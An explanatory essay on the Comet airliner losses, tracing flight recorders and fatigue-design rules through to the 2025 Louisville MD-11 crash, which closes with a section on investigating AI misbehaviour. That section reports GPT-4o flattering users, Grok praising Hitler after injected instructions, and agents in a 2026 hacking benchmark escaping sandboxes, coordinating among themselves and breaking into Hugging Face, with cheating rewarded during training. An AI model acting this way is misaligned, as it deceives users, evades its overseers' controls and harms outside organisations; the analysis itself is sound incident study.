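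Warren proposed a closed loop of steel wire that took two minutes to go round. The wire would pass one magnetic head that erased the old sound and then another that recorded the new, so the loop would always hold the last two minutes. In a crash the power would fail and the erasing would stop. The device did not need to play anything back or reproduce sound well, so it could be smaller, lighter and cheaper than an ordinary recorder. Warren wanted one in all major aircraft, especially new types.

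He expected the crew to have some warning in accidents caused by structural failure, bad weather, errors of judgment or over-controlling, but none in those caused by fuel-tank explosions or sabotage. The Indian court had considered most of the causes he listed as giving a warning in its inquiry after Calcutta, which supports his memory of where the idea came from. But he was wrong about structural failure, at least for the Comet, because a pressure cabin can burst without warning.

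Warren and his supervisor, Tom Keeble, sent the memorandum to de Havilland's agents in Melbourne, the British transport ministry and the International Civil Aviation Organisation, among others, but nobody replied. In late 1955 a Commonwealth advisory council on aeronautical research discussed the proposal and decided not to act because of practical difficulties. John Bibo, an airline engineer on the council, told Sear that its members were mainly worried about metal fatigue and did not think a voice recorder would pick up that kind of failure.

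### The prototype

Warren decided to build a recorder and demonstrate it. Tych Mirfield, an instrument maker, had one ready by the end of 1957 that recorded on steel wire 0.05 mm thick. It kept four hours of speech instead of two minutes, and also recorded eight instrument readings as a series of beeps, pitched to keep them separate from the voices. A louder beep meant a higher reading, but the readings were accurate only to about 5 per cent.

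Three engineers at the laboratory, Lane Sear (the grandfather of the historian), Ken Fraser and Walter Boswell, designed better electronics for a second version, which flew in March 1962. They had to deal with the uneven speed of the wire, which could change the pitch and length of a beep on playback. Their solution was to represent each reading by the number of cycles in the beep:

cycles = frequency × duration

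If the wire runs 5 per cent slow, the frequency falls by 5 per cent and the beep lasts about 5 per cent longer, so the number of cycles stays the same. The tone was 3,500 cycles per second and the recorder took 24 readings per second, so one beep could contain at most about 146 cycles. Miscounting by one cycle would then give an error of about 0.7 per cent, which fits the 1 per cent uncertainty Sear reports.

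Only the recording had to survive a crash, so the engineers put it in a separate box from the electronics. *The Black Box* (Warren and Fraser, 1998) explains that the engineers chose wire because it could withstand more heat than magnetic tape and held more in the same space. A fireproof case of steel and asbestos further protected the wire. The wire survived an intense fire test in 1962, but *Black Box* (Fraser, 2023) says that nobody had tested whether the recorder could survive an impact.

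British manufacturers later used wire recorders in airliners. *Aviation Recorder Overview*, a history by the American accident investigator Grossi (2006), notes that the wire stood up well to fire but often broke into several pieces on impact and tangled. The early American recorders used metal foil, and airlines mounted most of them near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where fire and impact destroyed or badly damaged the recordings. In the 1960s the FAA made airlines move them as far back in the aircraft as was practical.

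The American crash standards also became much tougher. According to Campbell's *Developments in Flight Recorder Equipment and Analysis*, a data recorder in 1958 had to survive 100 g (100 times the acceleration of gravity) for 11 milliseconds. By 1992 the requirement was 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds. If the deceleration is constant, multiplying it by the time gives the change in speed. The 1958 test was therefore equivalent to stopping from about 24 mph, and the 1992 test from about 485 mph, almost the Comet's cruising speed.

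### Whether the Comet produced the flight recorder

In 1953, Warren had only an idea for a flight recorder, and other engineers had already built recorders for flight data. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*, an official Australian account, gives him too much credit by saying he invented the world's first flight recorder that year.

In the late 1940s, a French recorder traced instrument readings on light-sensitive paper. Historians usually credit it to François Hussenot, a flight-test engineer. The paper could burn, and the traces tended to disappear if light reached them. The first practical recorder with crash protection appeared in the United States in 1953, and James Ryan, an engineering professor at the University of Minnesota, usually gets the credit. In this type of recorder, needles scratched a line for each instrument on a strip of metal foil.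 The foil moved 6 inches an hour, so the last minute of a flight took up a tenth of an inch, and investigators had to read it through a microscope.

American regulators also wanted recorders long before the Comet flew. After a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s, the Civil Aeronautics Board drafted a rule requiring them, but withdrew it in 1944 because wartime shortages had delayed the equipment. The Board tried again in 1947 and gave up a year later because suitable recorders still did not exist. A third rule followed in 1957, after officials found that suitable equipment existed. It covered aircraft that flew above 25,000 ft, which suggests that the coming jet age had some influence. But Grossi traces the American rules to the crashes of the 1940s and does not mention the Comet.

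The Cohen inquiry does not seem to connect the Comet losses to the origin of flight recorders either. In the list of contents printed by the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, the headings for Cohen's recommendations (paragraphs 140 to 155) cover fatigue, the use of government laboratories, unlicensed crew and scientific research, but none mentions a recorder.

The Comet losses are more clearly linked to the origin of the voice recorder. Sear found no dispute that Warren was the first to propose one, and Warren was thinking about the Comet when he did. In June 1958 Robert Hardingham of the ARB visited the Melbourne laboratory, saw the prototype and immediately arranged for Warren to demonstrate it in London. Hardingham had been the ARB's chief executive at the time of the Cohen inquiry. Sear does not record his reasons for arranging the demonstration, though the Comet may have been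 one.

### How recorders became compulsory

Australian officials were less enthusiastic, and later accounts have treated them harshly. Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* quotes the Department of Civil Aviation's opinion that the device had little immediate use in civil aviation. Sear found the letter containing this opinion, dated July 1958. In the next paragraph of the letter, however, the department offered to arrange trials and thought the recorder would be valuable for test flying and for the early service of new types of aircraft, as the Comet had been in 1952.

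An accident in Australia changed the department's position. On 10 June 1960 a Fokker Friendship crashed into the sea off Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. The board of inquiry could not find the cause, and said that a record of the pilots' conversation and the instrument readings would have been enlightening. The government accepted the board's recommendation to fit recorders, which Warren and Fraser mistakenly call a judicial order. In March 1961 the minister announced that airliners would have to carry recorders by January 1963.

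The airlines ordered 70 American sets instead of the Melbourne design. The department had asked for a separate channel for each of four microphones, which was possible on magnetic tape but not on a single wire. The American voice recorders proved unreliable, so the government postponed the deadline. Dates on paper can therefore give a misleading idea of what aircraft carried:

| Deadline | Requirement | What happened |
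|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1958 | United States: data recorders in airliners over 12,500 lb that flew above 25,000 ft | Recorded height, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time |
| 1 January 1963 | Australia: voice recorders | Government moved the date to 1965; airlines overcame the difficulties in 1967 |
| 1 July 1966 | United States: voice recorders in turbine-powered airliners | Extended to pressurised four-engined piston airliners on 1 January 1967 |
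| After June 1972 | Britain: voice recorders | Followed the Staines crash, which killed 118 people |

Australia was the first country to make voice recording compulsory, as the Defence Science and Technology Group says, but American airlines may have been the first to comply with such a rule. A Viscount that crashed near Winton, Queensland, in September 1966, almost three months after the first American deadline, had no voice recorder.

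### Pilots and privacy

Airline pilots objected to being constantly recorded in the cockpit. Their Australian federation argued that no other group of workers had to accept this, and that pilots would be responsible for the device without controlling it or knowing how their employers or the courts might use the tapes. In 1960 its spokesman said that pilots would object if the recorder became a spy, and a few months later he supported it in principle. This was a more conditional objection than in the popular version, in which the federation swore that no aircraft would take off with Big Brother listening.

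Warren had expected this objection. With a two-minute loop, the recorder would erase everything the pilots had said in flight by the time they finished taxiing in. His prototype kept four hours of recording, so it lacked that protection. The Australian government restored it in 1961 by requiring a device that would erase the conversation after a successful flight.

Erasing did not help if someone seized the recording first. In February 1983 a man hijacked an Airbus flying from Perth to Melbourne, and the police wanted to use the tape to show that his voice had been in the cockpit. The airline refused to hand it over, so the police seized it with a search warrant. The pilots' federation authorized its president to tell every pilot in Australia to switch the recorders off if anyone read the tape. The police could not decode it, and the accident investigators had orders not to transcribe it.

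In 1984 Parliament barred prosecutors from using the recordings in criminal cases against crew members, and employers from using them for discipline. Under provisions that Sear dates to 1995, courts could still order their use in some civil cases, but not against the crew. This seems a sensible compromise, because investigators depend on pilots leaving the recorder on, and losing a piece of evidence in an occasional prosecution is a fairly small loss by comparison.

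Legal protection matters more now that recordings are longer. American voice recorders originally kept 30 minutes of sound, and later two hours. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a final rule published on 2 February, raised this to 25 hours in new aircraft, 750 times as long as Warren's loop. AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft* gives the main reason, which is that if an aircraft keeps flying after an incident, a two-hour recorder may overwrite the conversation before investigators ask for it.

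The rule carries out a mandate from Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). Under FAA guidance, it applies to airliners built since 16 May 2025 and to certain other aircraft built from 2 February 2027. The FAA corrected typographical errors in the regulations on 8 May 2026 but did not change the 25-hour requirement. According to PolicyRisk (2026), the rule does not cover older aircraft, but the 2024 law requires operators to refit certain existing aircraft within six years.

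### What a recorder would have shown at Elba

A later Australian accident suggests what a recorder could have contributed to the Comet investigation. On 31 December 1968, a Viscount broke up as it descended towards Port Hedland in Western Australia, killing all 26 people on board. Campbell reports that its voice and data recorders both worked. They showed a normal flight down to about 7,000 ft, then a sudden catastrophe. Investigators found the cause in the wreckage, where a fatigue crack had grown from a hole in the lower part of the right wing's main spar.

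The recordings from the Elba aircraft would probably have looked much the same. Its broken-off radio message already suggested that the crew had no warning. With a voice recorder and the four measurements that American airliners had to record from 1958, investigators could have compared the suspected causes like this:

| Suspected cause | What the recorders would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| Severe gust or violent use of the controls | A sharp change in vertical acceleration before the break-up |
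| Fault in the flying controls | An unplanned change in height, speed or heading, and comments from the crew |
| Fire that developed slowly | A warning, then the crew discussing what to do |
| Fuel-tank explosion, bomb or burst cabin | Normal flight, then a sudden end |

A recording with no sign of alarm would have improved on the Abell Committee's list by making most kinds of fire, the committee's leading suspect, less likely. But investigators who followed Warren's memorandum might have suspected a fuel tank or sabotage, the sudden causes he had in mind. The noise of the break-up might have helped, although Bibo doubted that a recorder based on the Minifon could pick up sounds other than speech.

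The date of recovery would also have mattered. The Navy raised parts of the Elba aircraft's rear fuselage on 22 February 1954. If a recorder had been among them and still readable, the two advisory boards could have known that the flight ended suddenly before they approved the return to service in early March. That might have made them more cautious, since few of the committee's modifications dealt with sudden failures. A recorder in the tail unit would not have been recovered until May, after the Naples loss.

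A recorder would have helped the Naples investigation most, because it had so little wreckage. A record of a normal climb that ended suddenly would have strengthened the case for a common cause. But a recorder fixed to the aircraft would have sunk in water that officials thought too deep for salvage, so the recorder would have had to break free and float. Canadian engineers later built a foam housing that contained a radio beacon and could be ejected from an aircraft before a crash. In 1964 they tested the housing with the Melbourne recorder inside and found no damage.

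Modern recorders would have narrowed the causes further. Since August 2002, new American airliners have had to record 88 measurements, including the thrust of each engine and any loss of cabin pressure. On the Elba aircraft, these measurements might have shown within days of recovery that the engines were running normally when the cabin burst, which took investigators months to establish from turbine shafts and paint marks. They would still have needed the roof panel to find the fatigue at the bolt hole, because none of the 88 measurements detects a crack growing in the skin.

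## How aircraft have been designed against fatigue since the Comet

Since 1954, designers have gradually stopped relying on predictions of when a structure will crack and started to assume that it already contains cracks. The Comet losses led directly to fatigue tests of complete pressure cabins. Most other modern fatigue design comes more from wing and tail failures, military losses and a theory of crack growth that engineers were still developing when Lord Cohen reported. Later accidents exposed gaps in each new rule. In November 2025, an engine tore off a cargo aircraft at Louisville, Kentucky, and investigators found fatigue cracks in the engine's mount.

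### New test rules and the Comet 4

After the accidents, the ARB wanted makers to test complete cabins in a water tank and to use at least two airframes for fatigue tests. It could ask for this without a new regulation because, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, new types in development often had to meet stricter requirements than the published ones.

The written rule followed on 1 July 1956. According to the FAA, its main condition was that makers put a whole cabin through repeated loadings, using one that had not already been through strength tests. De Havilland's 1953 test would have met neither requirement, because the company used only part of a cabin and had already loaded it to 2P, which protected the window corners from fatigue. Testing one fresh, complete cabin still doesn't show how much fatigue life varies between airframes, which is presumably why the ARB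 wanted a second one.

Lord Cohen also recommended wider use of strain gauges, and research into the ductility of aluminium alloys, the distribution of stress in fuselage skin, and what happens when pressure takes the metal beyond its yield point. De Havilland and the RAE had disagreed about these subjects in court.

BOAC put the redesigned Comet 4 into service on 4 October 1958, with the first jet passenger flights across the Atlantic. Pan American followed with the Boeing 707 22 days later. The FAA suggests that withdrawing the Comet's certificate in 1954 opened the market to other makers. The four-year gap helped them, but the 707 could carry roughly twice as many passengers as the Comet 4 and would have been hard to compete with anyway.

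### Safe-life: dividing a test result by a factor

Under the safe-life rule, engineers test a part until it fails, divide its life by a factor that allows for variation between parts, and retire every part of that type at the resulting age. The FAA says the Comet followed this rule, with a target of 10,000 flights. That description is a little generous, because de Havilland had not derived the target from a test. Its test section later lasted 18,000 loadings, a factor of only 1.8 over the target.

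The Cohen inquiry's figures for scatter suggest how large the factor should have been. A range of 9 to 1 gave a standard deviation of about 0.55 in the natural logarithm of the life. If no more than one cabin in 1,000 is to fail before retirement, the safe life must be 3.09 standard deviations below the median:

factor = e^(3.09 × 0.55) = 5.5

This works only if the engineers know the median, and a test cabin may be stronger or weaker than most. Allowing for that uncertainty increases the standard deviation to 0.55 × √(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of cabins tested:

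| Cabins tested | Factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 |
| Very many | 5.5 |

Testing a second cabin makes the biggest difference, so the ARB's demand for two airframes was sensible. Regulators have often accepted factors of about 3 to 5, because most well-made structures vary less than the inquiry's figures suggest.

Dividing de Havilland's test result by a large safety factor would not have prevented the Comet crashes. A factor of 11 reduces the 18,000 flights to a safe life of about 1,600, and both lost aircraft had made fewer flights than that. The factor allows for variation among similar cabins, but the test section was not similar to the cabins in service. Dividing the tank aircraft's corrected life of 2,500 flights by the same factor gives a safe life of only about 230.

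Safe-life design is also wasteful. With a factor of 5.5, a typical part is scrapped after 18 per cent of its life. It can also fail to catch a part that leaves the factory with a serious flaw, because tests on sound parts can't predict how long a flawed one will last. In December 1969 an American F-111, a military aircraft with wings that swept back in flight, lost a wing after little more than 100 flying hours. Inspectors had missed a crack that had been in the wing's steel pivot fitting since it was made.

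The US Air Force then gave the surviving F-111s a proof test at about −40°F. Cold makes the steel more brittle, so a shorter crack will break it. Any crack in a fitting that passed therefore had to be very small, and would need to grow much longer before it became dangerous at ordinary temperatures. The Comet's proof test had relied on the same principle, but a crack it missed could become dangerous after far less growth.

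### Fail-safe: surviving the first break

A fail-safe structure is designed so that if one part breaks, the others can carry its load. Designers usually provide an alternative load path, such as a second beam beside the first. In a pressure cabin, they can also add crack stoppers, which are straps fastened around the inside of the skin. When a crack reaches a strap, the strap takes part of the tension. This lowers the stress at the crack's tip, and the crack stops or turns. If it turns, a flap of skin may open and let the air out without destroying the cabin.

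The Comet had some of this protection by accident, at the rivet holes over the wing, but it was not dependable.

From 1956, American rules allowed manufacturers to choose between safe-life and fail-safe design. The FAA notes that fail-safe structures can be heavier and more complex, but they depend less on predicting when the first crack will appear.

A second load path can carry the load for only a limited time after the first one fails. If two equal members share a load and one breaks, the stress in the other doubles. Under Withey's fifth-power law, a crack in the surviving member then grows 32 times as fast. That member has usually made as many flights as the one that broke, so it may already be cracked.

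On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter lost its right tailplane while approaching Lusaka in Zambia. The nose dropped and the aircraft crashed, killing all six people on board. A fatigue crack had broken the upper chord of the tailplane's rear spar, the member along the top edge of that beam. Boeing had included a middle chord to take over the load if this happened, but the rest of the spar still failed. On this version of the 707, Boeing had also made part of the tailplane's skin from stainless steel, which changed how loads passed through the structure, but it had not fatigue-tested the new design.

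British investigators blamed metal fatigue combined with inadequate fail-safe design, and considered the inspection procedures a contributory factor. Later checks found cracks in the rear spars of 38 of the 521 aircraft with the same type of tailplane, or about 7 per cent. The fail-safe rule had required designers to show that a damaged structure would be strong enough, but not that someone would find the damage before the next part broke.

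### Damage tolerance and the growth of a crack

In December 1978 the FAA added damage tolerance to 14 CFR 25.571, its fatigue rule for large aircraft. The manufacturer must work out where cracks, corrosion or accidental damage could occur and how quickly they would spread, then set inspections that will find the damage while the structure can still carry the loads the rule specifies. Manufacturers could still use the safe-life approach for parts where this was impractical. Landing gear is the usual example, because its hard, highly stressed steel can break from a crack too small to find reliably.

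To set an inspection interval, engineers need to know how fast a crack grows. Paris and Erdogan's law gives the rate:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

For a crack with two growing tips, *a* is half its total length. *N* is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth of *a* in one cycle. Engineers measure the constants *C* and *m* on samples of the material. ΔK is the range of the stress intensity factor, which describes how severe the stress is around the crack's tip. In a wide, flat sheet:

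ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

Here Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in the cycle.

Suppose that each flight loads a cabin's skin from zero to 15,000 lb per square inch, or 15 ksi (thousands of lb per square inch). Reasonable illustrative values for an aluminium alloy are m = 4 and C = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, with lengths in inches and stresses in ksi. The law then becomes:

da/dN = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 15⁴ × π² × a² ≈ 0.0002a²

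Adding up the flights between an initial half-length a₀ and a critical half-length a_c gives:

N = 5,000 × (1/a₀ − 1/a_c)

The crack becomes critical when the stress intensity reaches the metal's fracture toughness. If the toughness is 60 ksi√in:

a_c = (60 / 15)² / π = 5.1 in

The critical crack is therefore about 10 in long from tip to tip. If inspectors can reliably find a crack half an inch long, a₀ is 0.25 in, and the time available is:

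N = 5,000 × (1/0.25 − 1/5.1) ≈ 19,000 flights

An inspection every 19,000 flights would be much too risky, because a crack could become detectable just after one inspection and critical just before the next. Dividing by 3 gives an interval of about 6,300 flights and at least two chances to find the crack. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Flights from detectable to critical | Inspection interval |
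|---|---|---|
| Original example | 19,000 | 6,300 |
| Inspectors can find a crack half as long | 39,000 | 13,000 |
| Critical crack is twice as long | 19,500 | 6,500 |
| Stress is 10 per cent higher | 12,800 | 4,300 |

In this example, better inspection helps much more than tougher metal because a crack is short for most of its life. It takes 10,000 flights to grow from half an inch to an inch, but only about 1,000 to grow from 5 inches to 10. Real calculations must also account for how a pressurised skin bulges around a crack, the effect of frames and rivets, and the varying loads of flight. The crack-growth law is less reliable for very short cracks.

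The same approach would probably have ruled out the original Comet. In the RAE's later tests, about 90 per cent of the life had gone by the time a crack at a window corner was a quarter of an inch long. A cabin that lasted 1,290 flights would then have had 129 left. Engineers would have had to check every highly stressed corner at a third of that interval, or every 43 flights, which is about every three weeks at the rate BOAC flew the Elba aircraft.

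### Many cracks at once

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 ft of its cabin roof at 24,000 ft over Hawaii. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft to her death, but the pilots landed safely. The 737 had made 89,680 flights between islands, each lasting about 24 minutes, and Boeing had designed it for 75,000.

Boeing had glued and riveted overlapping panels of skin together along the length of the cabin. The glue was supposed to carry much of the load. Where the glue had failed, the load passed through the countersunk rivets instead, and cracks formed at many holes in the same row.

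Boeing had designed the cabin to survive a crack 40 in long, with straps that would turn the crack so that a flap of skin opened. This protection depended on the metal ahead of the crack being sound. On the Aloha aircraft, that metal contained other cracks, which could join up before the straps worked as intended.

Many short cracks together can weaken a structure considerably. Suppose rivets are an inch apart and each hole is 0.16 in across, leaving 0.84 in of metal between holes. A 0.1 in crack on each side of every hole reduces this to 0.64 in and raises the average stress in the remaining metal by 31 per cent. Each of these cracks is far shorter than the half-inch crack in the inspection example.

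The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, fairly blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage. But the accident also exposed a problem with damage tolerance. Although the 737 predated the 1978 rule, an inspection interval calculated for one crack in otherwise sound metal would have been unsafe for any aircraft with cracks along a whole row of rivets.

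In 2010 the FAA issued a rule to address this widespread cracking. Makers of large airliners must set a limit of validity, which is the number of flights or flying hours for which their tests and analysis support the maintenance programme. Airlines cannot fly an aircraft beyond that limit unless new evidence justifies an extension. The rule effectively added an overall safe life to damage tolerance, because inspectors cannot be expected to find every small crack in an ageing airframe.

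### How much came from the Comet

A Martin 202 airliner lost a wing to fatigue in the United States in 1948, and so did one of de Havilland's own Doves in Western Australia in 1951. Engineers therefore already accepted that wings had limited lives, and the Comet made them apply the same idea to cabins. The FAA calls the Comet the aircraft from which the industry learned how pressurised fuselages behave in fatigue, which seems right.

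Military losses had more influence on damage tolerance than the Lusaka crash did. After fatigue broke the wings of several B-47 bombers in 1958, the US Air Force set up a programme to manage the structural life of its aircraft. After the loss of an F-111, it concluded that safe-life tests were not enough, and in 1974 it made damage tolerance a requirement, four years before the civil rule. Lusaka strengthened the case for change in civil aviation, but the main idea was already in use.

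The theory behind the calculations also began elsewhere. Alan Griffith had explained the fracture of brittle materials at Farnborough in 1920, using experiments on glass, and George Irwin developed the idea for metals at the US Naval Research Laboratory. The Comet provided an early practical case in 1955, when Alan Wells, a British welding researcher, used fracture mechanics to analyse how its fatigue cracks had reached a critical length. Paul Paris, who later gave his name to the crack growth law, worked with Boeing in the same period.

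The Comet's influence on Boeing's fail-safe cabins is harder to judge. Boeing rolled out the 707 prototype in May 1954, before the repeated loading tests in the Farnborough tank had begun, so those tests cannot have inspired its basic structure. Boeing also had experience with earlier pressurised aircraft, and designers had used several load paths in wings since the 1930s.

The Comet most likely made Boeing more careful with a design philosophy it had already chosen. Airlines did not start flying the 707 until 1958, and Boeing redesigned and widened the fuselage before then, so the Comet findings probably affected the details or the amount of testing. John Cunningham, de Havilland's test pilot, later recalled American makers admitting that the same thing would have happened to them if it had not happened to the Comet first. His account is second-hand and flatters his company, but it is plausible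 because the international rules that Britain shared had not required cabin fatigue tests.

### Louisville, 2025

All of these rules were in force by the time UPS Flight 2976 crashed on 4 November 2025. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11 freighter, lost its left engine and the pylon that held it under the wing just after the nose rose for take-off. It climbed about 30 ft before hitting buildings beyond the runway. All three crew members and 12 people on the ground died.

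According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the flight recorder stored about 450 measurements and survived the crash. But the evidence of fatigue came from the broken metal, as it had with the Comet. The rear of the pylon hung from the wing by two lugs, fittings with holes that held a single spherical bearing. Each lug had broken in two places, and investigators found fatigue cracks at three of the four breaks.

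The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, released in January 2026, also describes fatigue cracks in the bearing's outer ring, or race. The cracks had started around the whole circumference, at the edge of a groove on the inside. Fatigue accounted for about 75 per cent of the fracture surface, and the rest had broken from overstress.

The damage could have spread because a broken race can change how the two lugs share the load, as was explained at a public hearing in May (Aviation Week, *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues*, 2026). Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, had concluded that if one lug failed, the other would hold. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that the regulator had understood the pair as a fail-safe design in which the first broken lug would be easy to see (quoted in NTD, *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic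 Gaps in Aircraft Safety*).

That assumption is flawed because the lugs were not independent. They held the same bearing and had probably gone through much the same loads, so one fault could damage both. Having two lugs protects against a flaw in one of them, but much less against a problem that affects the whole joint.

Boeing had received warnings. The first was a broken race in 2002 that left one lug bent. In September 2007 a maintenance company found another broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety board decided this was "not a safety issue", partly because its analysis showed practically no crack growth. Violette said the report of the actual lug crack had not reached the safety process that Boeing shared with the FAA.

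Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new part to airlines, but did not ban the old one. In a 2011 service letter, Boeing described four earlier race failures and said they would not endanger a flight, but did not mention damage to the lugs. UPS later argued it had relied on this assurance when it decided its maintenance programme did not need to change, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026).

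The inspections were also further apart than Boeing had assumed. In its 2007 assessment, Boeing expected mechanics to look at the mount every 30 months, alternating between two inspections that were each done every 60 months. UPS had a 72-month interval for both inspections and had last done them on the same day in October 2021. Mechanics lubricated the bearing 17 days before the crash, but that task was separate from the inspections.

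A more thorough inspection of the lugs might have prevented the crash. It was originally due at 19,900 flights, but in 2014 Boeing applied to postpone it to 29,260, using a fatigue calculation from the aircraft's certification, and the FAA agreed. The Louisville aircraft crashed after 21,043 flights, 1,143 flights after the original due point. Nobody has shown that the cracks were large enough to find at 19,900 flights, but the postponement meant that this inspection wasn't required before the crash.

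The evidence from service should have counted against the extension. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* lists five bearing failures before Boeing's application, at between 6,058 and 13,650 flights. These failures do not show how long a lug lasts. But if a broken bearing changes the stress in the lug, an inspection interval calculated for a sound joint is no longer reliable. In the worked example, 10 per cent more stress shortened the interval by about a third.

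Part of the problem was that the pylon's supplier had classified the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, meaning parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft. According to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, an FAA witness told the hearing that the bearing should be in that category too, because its failure could make the lugs less resistant to fatigue. Damage tolerance depends on engineers analysing the right parts, and they had left out the bearing, which apparently failed first.

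UPS grounded its MD-11s within three days, and the next day the FAA barred all MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected them and made any necessary repairs. The Comet had kept its certificate of airworthiness until after the second crash. UPS found broken races on three more of its aircraft and retired the fleet. In May 2026 the FAA allowed the type to return to service with new bearings and more frequent inspections.

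The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In closing remarks (NTSB, 2026), its chair hoped to have the final report by May 2027. The investigation was still open on the first anniversary of the crash, according to LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*.

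## How the causes of AI misbehaviour have been investigated so far

AI companies have published several explanations of why their models misbehaved, and in August 2026 outside researchers checked part of one of them. The explanations are most convincing when the company could reverse a recent change and see the behaviour stop. They are weaker for the break-ins of 2026, in which models got into other organisations' computers during safety tests. The companies suspect that training contributed to the break-ins, but by early October 2026 no outsider had published a check of this.

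A trained model is hard to investigate because nobody wrote the rules it follows. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns text into numbers and combines them with billions of others, called parameters, to calculate what text should come next. A training program, not an engineer, sets the parameters. It starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the output comes closer to examples or earns a higher score. An engineer can print out every parameter and still not know which ones make the model flatter people. The Comet's investigators could at least look up the stress that de Havilland had calculated for a window corner. People investigating a model have to work from records of its inputs and outputs, and from saved copies they can run again.

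### Faults that followed a recent change

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company first attributed the behaviour to focusing too much on short-term feedback from users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training changes behind the April update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For the April update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company believed that together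 they had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its evidence supports only part of it. Going back to the previous version restored more balanced answers, so the cause was somewhere in the update, but that does not show which change was responsible. Testing every combination of three changes would require 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the model, and OpenAI had made more than three changes.

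The company had no test for flattery before the launch. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests and a small trial with users looked good. Willison had called the first explanation "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he compared the second to a good postmortem of a computer outage. He is a software developer and was judging the published text, without access to the training records.

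xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an easier fault to isolate. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, made antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In an apology on X four days later, xAI blamed outdated code that had added instructions to the text Grok receives before it answers. For 16 hours these had told it, among other things, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. The company said it had identified the harmful lines by experiment. That is quick to do when the suspect is a few sentences that an engineer can delete and put back.

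xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. This seems too strong, since a different model might have received the same instructions without praising Hitler. The instructions set the behaviour off, much as the bolt hole may have started the Elba fracture, but something in the model made it easy to set off. xAI had put some of Grok's instructions online, so outsiders could read those, but they could not repeat the company's experiments with the old code.

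### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 was much harder to explain, because it involved hundreds of copies of a model and lasted for days. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computers, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which could use tools and take many steps without a person directing them, in closed-off computing environments called sandboxes. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had got out onto the internet broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced a security incident.

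About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The agents left far more evidence than the Comet's crew did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents exchanged on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

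In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described a rare combination of circumstances. Some tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. The evidence about impossible tasks is striking. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore this many times as likely to come up as a solved one:

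(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

This does not separate difficulty from persistence, because agents with hard tasks also had reason to work longer, and OpenAI found that longer work made an agent more likely to join the board. The count of unsolved tasks is also slightly odd, because ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible, but OpenAI's models left only 22 per cent unsolved. Either the estimate was too high or some models passed impossible tasks by cheating. Cheating is plausible, since METR understood that OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

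OpenAI tested the effect of one set of conditions, the instructions and software it gives its customers. In preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with these additions. This is good evidence that leaving them out of the test setup contributed to the attacks, but it does not explain why the models behaved so badly without them.

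OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions from past training runs and found that cheating had become more common as training went on and had sometimes been rewarded. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found the original and copied it, and training then reinforced that behaviour. Agents had also begun leaving each other messages during training in May. The increase in cheating could be explained by training having taught the models to cheat. But models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model may find more ways to cheat. Telling these explanations apart would require a second training run without the flawed tasks.

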